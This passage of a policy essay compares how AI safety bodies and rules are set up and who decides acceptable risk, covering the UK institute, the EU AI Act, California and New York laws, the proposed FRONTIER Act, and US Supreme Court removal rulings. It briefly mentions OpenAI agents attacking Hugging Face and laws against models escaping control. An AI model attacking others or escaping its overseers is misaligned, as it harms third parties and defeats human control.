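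According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the AI Security Institute (2026) published the four-page letter on 30 November because Burnham had asked it to. Unlike the Governor of the Bank of England, who must publicly explain a missed inflation target, the institute has no duty to publish its warnings, so a Prime Minister who disliked its conclusions could have kept them private. Burnham evidently wanted people to read this letter, since he used it to support his call for an international agreement.

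He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a cyber security bill, but no AI regulator. He asked other governments to agree that AI should do what people want, that developers should be open about risks, that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and that AI should be kept away from bad actors. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies. It will therefore help write rules for others, though its own role still depends on ministers' decisions. The latest Budget provided £500 million for testing advanced AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so the institute's share isn't clear from that figure.

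### Who should decide how much risk to accept?

Two parliamentary committees examined these arrangements in the autumn of 2026 and gave somewhat different answers. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, criticised a patchy legal system in which no single body coordinates regulation. According to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single regulator "to set policy, monitor performance" and enforce the rules. Taken literally, the power to set policy would give the regulator a good deal of goal independence.

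In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's expertise but emphasised that it isn't a regulator. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, the first being that acceptable harms and risk thresholds haven't been defined. It concluded that decisions about which risks society should accept must "ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

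The committee was right to list this gap first, because the other nine are hard to close until it is closed. A regulator with the power to halt a model needs to know when to use that power, and a company needs to know what its safety evidence must prove. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports in its summary of the evidence that companies currently apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

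The committee recommended that ministers decide how much risk is acceptable, that the institute supply technical evidence, and that a new regulator, separate from the institute, enforce the resulting requirements. The regulator would be able to demand independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. A significant change in a model or its safeguards would trigger a new assessment. The committee wanted a bill in the next session of Parliament.

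Suppose ministers decide that getting round a model's safeguards must take an expert at least 40 hours. A developer has set its own threshold at 10 hours, and the institute's experts need 25. Today the developer could release the model because it has met its own threshold. Under the committee's plan, the regulator could delay the release until the safeguards improved, because 25 hours falls short of the ministers' threshold.

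However, ministers may find it hard to give a number. In *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, Rough (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. If ministers told the regulator only to prevent "unacceptable" risks, it would have to decide which risks those were. It would then have goal independence in the weaker sense, although the committee wanted the government to decide. Ministers also have a reason to prefer vague wording, since they could claim credit for being strict and blame the regulator for whatever it allowed.

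Separating the regulator from the institute may make developers more willing to show unreleased models to the institute's scientists, who couldn't punish them. It might also keep the institute's aim of supporting growth from interfering with enforcement. For a similar reason, the US Congress in 1974 split the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But a separate regulator would need its own experts to judge the institute's findings, and people who can test the most advanced models are scarce. The committee itself warned that the government can't manage AI safety without the right skills.

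Australia is moving towards a similar division. Its government announced on 10 November that a new regulator would enforce independent evaluation and incident reporting for advanced AI companies, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). A parliamentary committee has also asked for more money for the existing safety institute. British ministers had made no such commitment by the end of November. In a September letter to the business committee's chair, Narayan (2026) promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

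### The American centre

The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to test for demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. He also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

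Like Kyle, Lutnick changed the objective without a new law, but he changed it more. A body that has to defend American companies against foreign rules may still test their models honestly, but a foreign government has some reason to doubt a favourable result. The centre's scientists could reduce that doubt by publishing their methods and letting others repeat the tests.

### A threshold the European Commission can move

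The European Union gave its AI Office far more power. Under the AI Act of 2024, the Commission, the EU's executive, can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test those models, and require a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office does this work but is legally part of the Commission.

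The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". EU lawmakers defined this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU's market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the products that companies build on a model. The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths, a sum of money or a probability. A separate code of practice gives more detail on which risks developers should examine.

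The Act's test for the most capable models is relative, since a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. On a literal reading, a model that meets the test this year could stop meeting it two years later because newer models had overtaken it, even if it was no safer. If every model became much safer, the most advanced ones would still meet it.

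The Act adds a measurable threshold to these words. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can try to prove otherwise, so the threshold assigns the burden of proof rather than limiting risk. Suppose one company uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a mediocre model, while another uses 6 × 10²⁴ and, through better methods, matches the best models in the world. The first company has to show why the strict duties shouldn't apply to it. The second falls outside the presumption, so the Commission would have to identify its model by other means, such as test results or the number of users.

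The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, for example if training becomes more efficient. It does this through a delegated act, a law it makes within limits set by the legislature. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object and can extend this by another three. Either can also revoke the power. The European Central Bank did not need their permission to change its inflation target in 2021.

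The Commission can't use this power to rewrite the definition of systemic risk, but it can change which companies face the strict duties by moving the threshold. Lowering it to 5 × 10²⁴ would bring in more companies, and raising it to 10²⁶ would let many out. Someone who wants technical experts to make that choice could object that commissioners also want Europe's AI industry to grow, while a supporter of political control could point out that both Parliament and the Council have a chance to stop them.

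### A goal stated in harms

California's lawmakers took a different approach in a 2025 law usually known as SB 53. They defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's advanced model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

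- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

This definition is much clearer than the EU's about what lawmakers want to prevent, and it doesn't go out of date when models become more efficient. But it sets a threshold only for the size of the harm. The word "material" leaves open whether a 1 in 100 or a 1 in a million chance counts. The nuclear safety goals did nearly the opposite, since they limited a resident's chance of death but didn't treat an accident that kills 1,000 people differently from many smaller ones. The definition also counts each incident separately. If a model contributed to ten incidents that each killed 40 people and injured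 nobody else, none would meet the definition, although 400 people would have died.

SB 53 largely lets developers decide how to judge the likelihood of catastrophe. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company doesn't follow its own published plan. A company that sets a strict threshold and fails to meet it may therefore face a penalty that a company with a lax threshold avoids. The state's technology department advises the legislature each year on whether to update definitions such as the 10²⁶ compute threshold for advanced models, but only the legislature can change them.

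New York's lawmakers adopted a very similar definition of catastrophic risk when they revised the RAISE Act. They also created an office to oversee large AI developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days unless lives are in immediate danger. The office can make rules, so it will have some influence over how companies interpret the definition.

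### South Korea's list of tasks

South Korea launched its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded research body. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gave it a basis in law, which the British and American institutes lacked when ministers created them. The Act lets the science minister run an institute to protect people's lives, health and property from AI. The institute's tasks include defining and analysing safety risks and developing ways to evaluate them.

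The institute defines risks, but its definitions don't bind companies, so this task falls short of goal independence. The Assembly left the compute threshold for safety duties to a presidential decree, and the science ministry enforces those duties. The law also allows the minister to run the institute but doesn't require it, so it describes the institute without guaranteeing that it will exist.

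### Which bodies are independent?

The British, American and South Korean institutes have neither goal independence nor insulation in law. In practice their scientists decide which tests to run and how to interpret the results, and a minister who ignored a well-respected institute might suffer politically. The British directors' letter is a sign of this sort of influence. But the influence depends on the minister's goodwill and on the companies' willingness to keep showing their models.

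In the EU, the Commission has some goal independence, because it interprets "systemic risk" and can move the threshold. It is also partly insulated from national governments, because commissioners may not take instructions from them. But the AI Office is not insulated from the commissioners, who choose its head and can direct its work.

New York's office has a more definite goal than the others, with limited room to interpret it. Fees from developers partly protect its budget, but the governor appoints the head of the department, with the state senate's consent, and can dismiss that person at will. Of these offices, it is the most like the hypothetical food agency, which can decide what "acceptably safe" means only as long as a politician accepts its decision.

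The regulator that the British business committee proposed could end up in any of these positions. If ministers couldn't easily dismiss its head and set it a threshold that others can measure, it would resemble the Bank of England's interest-rate committee. If they gave it only a vague instruction and kept the power to dismiss its head, it would have to choose how much risk to accept while worrying about whether ministers would approve.

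## Who sets the goal when standards bodies and private verifiers write the rules?

If a law requires AI developers to keep risks "acceptable", someone must still decide what counts as acceptable for a particular model. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly left this to people outside government, such as engineers on standards committees, private assessors and the developers themselves. The usual reason is that these people know the technology. But a committee that works out how to measure a risk can easily end up deciding how much of it society should bear, and voters may never notice that anyone made the decision.

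### How a technical standard gets legal force

A technical standard describes how to make, test or manage something, and companies can ignore it unless a law gives them a reason to follow it. Sometimes the law makes it compulsory. American nuclear regulators, for example, require reactor owners to follow parts of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' pressure vessel code.

In the European Union, lawmakers usually state a requirement in general terms, and the European Commission asks a standards body to work out the technical details. For AI, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of Europe's national standards bodies. A committee drafts the standard and the national bodies vote on it. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to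 meet the requirement.

A company may use its own method instead of the standard, but it then has to show regulators that the method is good enough, and they may not agree. That gives companies a strong reason to follow the standard. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that a standard of this type, called a harmonised standard, is part of EU law.

### Europe's late standards

EU lawmakers gave harmonised standards a large role in the AI Act, especially for "high-risk" systems such as software that sorts job applications or marks exams. Under Article 9, the developer must reduce a system's risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", but lawmakers didn't say who decides what is acceptable. A standard could set a numerical limit, such as the largest gap in error rates between men and women that a recruitment system may have. It could instead require developers to set and document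 their own limits, as the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices does.

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making. They worried that these bodies have little experience with fundamental rights, civil society groups struggle to take part, and the European Parliament can't veto a harmonised standard. Parliament can veto a change to the AI Act's compute threshold, so it has more control over that number than over a standard that might decide how much discrimination a recruitment system may produce.

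In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by the end of April 2025, and the committee missed that date. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The standards were meant to explain duties that the EU has since postponed to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts. If a standards body fails to deliver, the Commission may write its own "common specifications", but it would then need the expertise that it had hoped to get from the standards body.

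### The Code of Practice

Until a harmonised standard exists, developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can use a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline. Most large American developers signed it, but Meta refused.

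The code's safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. But it sets its own criteria for whether each risk is acceptable. It must justify them and leave a margin of safety. Normally it divides a risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It also promises not to go ahead with a model that fails its criteria.

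Two developers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models. For example, Company A might rule out any model that helps a biology student make a known virus, while Company B rules out only a model that helps a trained virologist design a new one. If each builds a model that can help the student but not the virologist, Company A has to stop and Company B can release its model.

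The Commission can object to Company B's criteria. Signing the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. But it has no acceptable risk level of its own to compare with the company's, so it would have to argue that a particular criterion is unreasonable.

### The FRONTIER Act's definition of "acceptable"

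American lawmakers have shown more interest in verification organisations, private assessors that a government licenses or registers to judge how well developers manage risk. The nonprofit Fathom developed and promoted the idea. The most detailed federal version is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill went to two House committees that day and had gone no further by early September.

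Under the bill, a developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million in the past three years must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It must also hire an auditor each year to check that it follows the plan. A developer that has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan and safeguards are good enough. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers.

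Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), risk mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the likelihood and size of both. Congress would therefore set the goal in words and leave several parties to interpret it. Developers would choose their own thresholds for which capabilities could be dangerous. Each verifier would propose its own "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies", which the Under Secretary would have to find adequate before granting a licence.

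Benefits and catastrophes have no common unit, so the verifier has to choose one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model produces benefits worth $50 billion a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that kills a million people. A verifier that counts each death as a loss of $10 million gets an expected loss of $10 billion a year and finds the risk acceptable.

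Another verifier might give extra weight to large disasters by raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.2, as advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission once proposed. A million deaths then count as almost 16 million, and the expected loss rises to about $158 billion, which makes the same model unacceptable. The verifiers agree about what the model can do and how likely the disaster is, but not about whether one disaster that kills a million people is worse than a million separate deaths. The exponent that reflects this judgment could sit in a technical appendix that few legislators would read.

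The definition also compares total benefits with total risk, so it doesn't require every safeguard that is worth its cost. In the same example, a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of disaster would save an expected $5 billion by the $10 million measure. But the model passes without it, so the definition gives the verifier no reason to ask for it. American nuclear regulators can order such improvements beyond what "adequate protection" requires.

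The sponsors also did not settle whether to count benefits that people could get from another model. If a safer competitor already provided $45 billion of the $50 billion, the first model would add only $5 billion. That is less than the expected loss, so the same verifier might reject the model.

The Under Secretary would have some control over these choices through licensing. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved failed to reach acceptable levels, unless the verifier had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, so a politician would make the final decision in an emergency. However, the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold above which the Act covers a model, but not lower it. If better methods let developers build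 dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

### California and Illinois

California's lawmakers started with a similar standard and then dropped it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that the 2025 drafts of a bill, SB 813, required a private body to present a plan that "ensures acceptable mitigation of risk". Developers of certified models would have had some protection if someone sued them for harm. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a later draft would have had a new state commission write minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems.

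The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains none of this. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must write criteria for choosing verifiers by January 2028. The agency should look for expertise in assessing risks and "identifying the metrics and methodologies that form the basis for that assessment". The verifiers therefore choose what to measure, and nobody defines how much risk is acceptable. Developers do not have to hire a verifier, and a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive.

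A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, it bars unregistered people from conducting audits for compliance with state law. These auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The legislature has in effect adopted standards that others write, including some that don't exist yet.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual outside audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement starts in 2028 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Developers write their own plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the auditor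 checks whether each developer follows its plan. A company could therefore pass its audit by following a weak plan. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act could object to the plan itself, but would have to decide how much risk is too much.

### Who pays the verifier?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage bonds that later failed. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, see the same conflict of interest when AI companies fund their own evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would choose and hire its own verifier. California's law lets verifiers accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

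A ban on paying for results removes the crudest incentive, but a verifier still wants its clients to come back. AI verifiers will probably have fewer clients than accountants do. If five developers were large enough to need a verifier and all paid equal fees to the same one, it would lose a fifth of its income if one left. It would have less to fear from a mistake, since under the FRONTIER Act people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct. It could lose its licence, but disasters are rare enough that a careless verifier might keep operating for many years.

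The bill includes some protection against this. Verifiers would have to report their funding and show they are independent of the industry, and the Under Secretary could order a new assessment to check a verifier's findings. Those checks could work well if the government has enough experts to recognise a bad assessment, but it would then need much of the expertise it hired verifiers to supply.

A verifier can depend on a developer for more than payment. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR may have reached the right conclusions anyway, but it could not easily have done the work without OpenAI's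 help.

The prospect of a job at the audited company creates another conflict of interest. An earlier draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends.

### A FINRA for AI

Other proposals would replace competing verifiers with a single self-regulatory organisation. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American stockbrokers fund and must join. It writes and enforces their rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In June 2026 Google proposed a similar body for AI. Under its plan, companies would submit new models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States.

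Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, published his own version on 14 July. Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a FINRA-style regulator that would report to the SEC. At the end of July the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Congress would have to pass a law to create a regulator with binding rules. Thomas thinks the president could use an existing statute to sponsor a voluntary version in the meantime.

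Thomas's design is more detailed than the other proposals. Every developer of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have to follow the organisation's rules. A government supervisor, probably in the Commerce Department, would control that threshold, because established companies have an interest in setting it to suit themselves.

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. They would serve for more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas relies on the board for independence because presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. On a board like FINRA's, with 12 public and 10 industry governors, five industry governors could therefore block a candidate they thought too strict. Thomas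 wants this double approval so that companies will respect the governors, but it would also tend to exclude people who think the companies' current practices are too dangerous.

Thomas expects a self-regulatory body to write one adequate set of rules and then stop unless somebody pushes it. He would therefore let the supervisor ask for a rule on a named subject by a deadline and impose its own if the response were inadequate. The supervisor would also have to approve every rule the body writes, partly for constitutional reasons. For example, if the supervisor asked for a rule on models that can find software flaws, the body might propose testing them for 30 days. The supervisor could accept this or explain why it wasn't enough and require 60 days.

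Thomas proposes no definition of acceptable risk. The board would write rules against catastrophic risk, so it would decide how much risk a model could pose, and the supervisor could send the decision back to the board. This arrangement resembles that of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, except that the regulated companies would elect nearly half the board's members.

### Voluntary standards

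Two voluntary standards, both published in 2023, already guide many companies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) states that its *AI Risk Management Framework* "does not prescribe risk tolerance". ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), requires an organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but the organisation chooses the criteria. An auditor can then certify that the organisation has a sound process for meeting them.

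Standards that let each company decide how much risk is acceptable make sense when banks, hospitals and small software firms all use them, since they face different risks. But when lawmakers rely on such standards for public safety, the decision ends up with the company that the law was supposed to restrain. California's auditor law mentions both NIST and ISO as sources of standards that an auditor might apply. A 2025 Texas law protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, as long as it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or a recognised equivalent.

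| Arrangement | What public officials decide | Who decides the acceptable risk level | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standards | The requirement, in words | The standards committee, or developers if it leaves the choice to them | The Commission, by refusing the standard or writing its own rules |
| EU Code of Practice | Whether to approve the code | Each developer | The Commission, if it finds the criteria inadequate |
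| FRONTIER Act | That benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Each verifier, using methods the Under Secretary approves | The Under Secretary, or the Commerce Secretary in an emergency |
| California's SB 813 | Who can be a designated verifier | Each verifier, for clients who choose to hire one | Nobody, though the state can drop a verifier |
| Illinois's SB 315 | That developers must publish and follow a plan | Each developer | The legislature, by changing the law |
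| Thomas's self-regulatory organisation | Which developers must join | A board with an independent majority | The supervising agency |
| NIST and ISO standards | Nothing binding | Each company | Nobody |

### Are private bodies faster and better informed?

Supporters of private rule-making argue that a legislature can't keep up with AI. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act because it would license people to assess developers' plans instead of writing technical standards into law. A verifier could change its tests in weeks, while Congress might take years to amend a statute.

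The evidence on speed is mixed. The experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice finished about two months late, while the standards committee will be more than a year and a half late even if it meets its new deadline. The committee needs agreement among many national bodies, which may help legitimacy but takes time. California gave its agency nearly 16 months to write criteria for verifiers. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, as the British institute estimated for software tasks, AI will be able to complete tasks almost 16 times as long by the agency's deadline.

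The argument from expertise is stronger. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that much. These engineers may be much better than officials at designing a test that a model can't easily cheat. But that knowledge doesn't settle whether society should accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster in exchange for cheaper medicine. American nuclear regulation separates the two kinds of decision fairly well. Engineers wrote the code for pressure vessels, but a public commission set the safety goal of 0.1% after consulting the public.

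Nguyen and colleagues want to protect the definition of "safe" by funding it only from outside the industry, while companies fund shared testing tools. This would deal with the conflict of interest, but the people writing the definition still wouldn't know how much risk the public will bear, and they would have no more authority to decide it than an engineer at a standards body. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend certifying a company's processes instead of a single test result, because models change so often. A process certificate would show that a company looks for dangers and responds to them, but not how much danger it accepts.

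The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a proposal to split the work further among several specialised private bodies. Each would develop tests for one type of risk, such as cyber or biological, under an agency that already knows the subject. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would decide which models the rules cover and set a minimum standard for every evaluator. Orders that block a model's release would stay with a government agency, or take effect only after one had reviewed them. This leaves the most political decisions with the government, although the centre's objective currently depends on the Commerce Secretary. Private bodies could still weigh risks differently above the minimum, and companies might look for the most lenient one.

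FINRA's history suggests that a private body may not keep control of such decisions for long. In 1934, Congress gave stock exchanges broad power to govern themselves, while the SEC kept a "shotgun" behind the door, as its chairman William O. Douglas put it. In 1975, after the exchanges' self-regulation had proved inadequate, Congress expanded the SEC's power to approve and change their rules. Cato's account presents this as a reason not to give one private organisation too many functions. An AI body that misjudged a serious risk would probably lose its independence in a similar way, and officials would then have to choose the acceptable risk level during a crisis.

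## Can the law keep such a body insulated and free to set its goals?

A government can protect an AI safety body from politicians, or let it decide how much risk is acceptable, only if the constitution allows it. Courts treat these two freedoms separately. American courts let Congress write very open mandates but now rarely let it insulate the officials who interpret them. European Union law tends to accept insulation more readily than open mandates. The British Parliament can grant or withdraw both freedoms.

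### Insulation in the United States

For ninety years Congress relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. By law, a president could remove FTC commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Court ruled that President Roosevelt had to obey that limit. Congress gave similar protection to dozens of other agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

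In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the officers who exercise it for him.

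Roberts thought an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. The FTC does this when it writes binding rules, decides cases or sues companies. He also treated deciding the meaning of the "startlingly abstract" words "unfair or deceptive" as executive power. On this reasoning, a regulator that decides what an open standard requires of companies is exercising the president's power. Congress could tell an AI regulator to prevent "unacceptable" risks, but the president could dismiss its heads for disagreeing with him about which risks are unacceptable.

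The ruling also changes bargains Congress made long ago. When the Court strikes down a protection against dismissal, it normally leaves the agency's powers in place. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, asked whether Congress would have given these agencies so much power had it known that presidents would control them. He thought Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take the power back, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Lawmakers who accept a strong regulator only because it will be independent can therefore end up with one that the president runs.

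Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution doesn't mention removal, that the Framers and later judges held a wide range of views about it, and that Congress had created independent commissions since 1887.

### The Federal Reserve's exception

On the same day, the Court reached the opposite result for the central bank, by five votes to four. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined both majorities. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, for allegedly making false statements on mortgage documents before she took office. The law lets a president remove a governor only "for cause".

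In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Roberts kept Cook in office for the time being because Trump had not given her proper notice or a chance to reply. Trump may try again, and the courts have yet to examine the allegation against her. But Roberts also held that her protection from removal is constitutional. He relied on the First Bank of the United States, which Congress created in 1791 with directors who answered to private shareholders, and the Second Bank, founded in 1816, where the president appointed only five of the 25 directors. In his view, the Federal Reserve continues this tradition of keeping politics out of monetary policy.

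Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's fear that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin a national bank's credit. This is close to the commitment explanation for delegation. But that explanation applies just as well to a nuclear regulator whose promises investors need to believe. It can't have been enough to decide the case, and the historical precedent was decisive.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett voted with the majority in *Slaughter* and dissented in *Cook*. She saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions and asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. She also asked whether all the Fed's regulatory powers are connected closely enough to monetary policy, and whether history might justify other exceptions. The government had not challenged the Fed's protection, so neither side had submitted written arguments on the point.

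Her objection is strong, because the Fed writes and enforces rules for private banks, which is what Roberts called executive power in the FTC's case. Part of Kavanaugh's answer was that leaving the question open could cause turmoil in the American and world economies. One way to reconcile the cases is to protect only the Fed's monetary policy and let the president control its bank regulation, as a White House order has tried to do. Daniel Tarullo, a former Fed governor, thinks this split wouldn't work, according to Brookings.

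The Fed is therefore a poor legal model for an American AI regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court might judge removal protections at other agencies by looking for similar bodies from the founding era. Slaughter's side cited three early boards, including one that checked the quality of the nation's coins, and Roberts replied that the president could remove the members of each. An AI regulator has no obvious counterpart from that period. Giving the job to the Fed would also be legally risky, because Roberts declined to endorse new Fed powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

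### What Congress can still protect

Congress may still create independent bodies to help it with its own work, as long as they exercise no executive power. For example, it could set up an AI testing office whose director serves a ten-year term and reports to Congress. The office could examine models that developers chose to submit and publish its findings. If Congress also let the office delay a release, the director would probably lose protection from removal.

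An insulated adviser can publish a warning that the government would rather keep private, though Tucker would say that an office that only gives advice doesn't need insulation. Britain's institute has no such protection.

Congress can also change how an agency makes decisions, and the Congressional Research Service mentions supermajority votes and quorums, which stop an agency from acting with too few members. Suppose an AI commission has five seats, the president's party may hold only three, and the law requires four votes to relax a safety rule. The president could dismiss both opposition members, but the remaining three couldn't relax any safety rule. If every decision required four votes, they couldn't tighten the rules either, even after a serious accident. This design protects existing rules better than it protects the commission's freedom to use its own judgement, and it assumes that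 courts will continue to allow limits on each party's seats.

A lower-ranking official may have more protection from dismissal than the head of an agency. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that *Slaughter* doesn't directly address removal protections for inferior officers, who work under someone the president appoints, or for civil servants. But the firm expects lawyers to argue that the president can dismiss them too.

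### Would a private board escape the ruling?

A president has no general power to dismiss the directors of a private organisation, which partly explains the interest in a FINRA for AI. But the courts can treat a body as part of the government even if Congress calls it a private corporation. The Supreme Court did so with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2010, because government officials appointed its members and it enforced federal law.

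A truly private board faces a different limit, the private nondelegation doctrine. It bars Congress from giving private parties the power to regulate others. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners fix wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a law under which boards of coal producers proposed prices and a federal commission approved or changed them. A private body may therefore propose rules as long as a public official has the final say.

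Courts have recently tested this kind of delegation in horse racing. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write safety and doping rules for racehorses and gave the FTC only a narrow power to reject them. A federal appeals court struck down the arrangement in 2022. Congress then allowed the FTC to rewrite the rules, and another appeals court upheld the amended law in 2023, but judges have continued to disagree about the authority's enforcement powers.

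Thomas's proposed AI board would meet this requirement through its government supervisor, but after *Slaughter* the president could dismiss that supervisor. A private board could still keep its own members in office, and a supervisor who overruled it would usually have to do so openly and give reasons. These protections are useful, but the board could set the acceptable risk level only while a presidential appointee agreed with it.

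### Open goals in the United States

American law is far more permissive about mandates without a numerical target. Congress may delegate as long as it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test the Supreme Court set out in 1928. The Court has struck down laws under this test only in 1935, when Congress had given the president almost no guidance.

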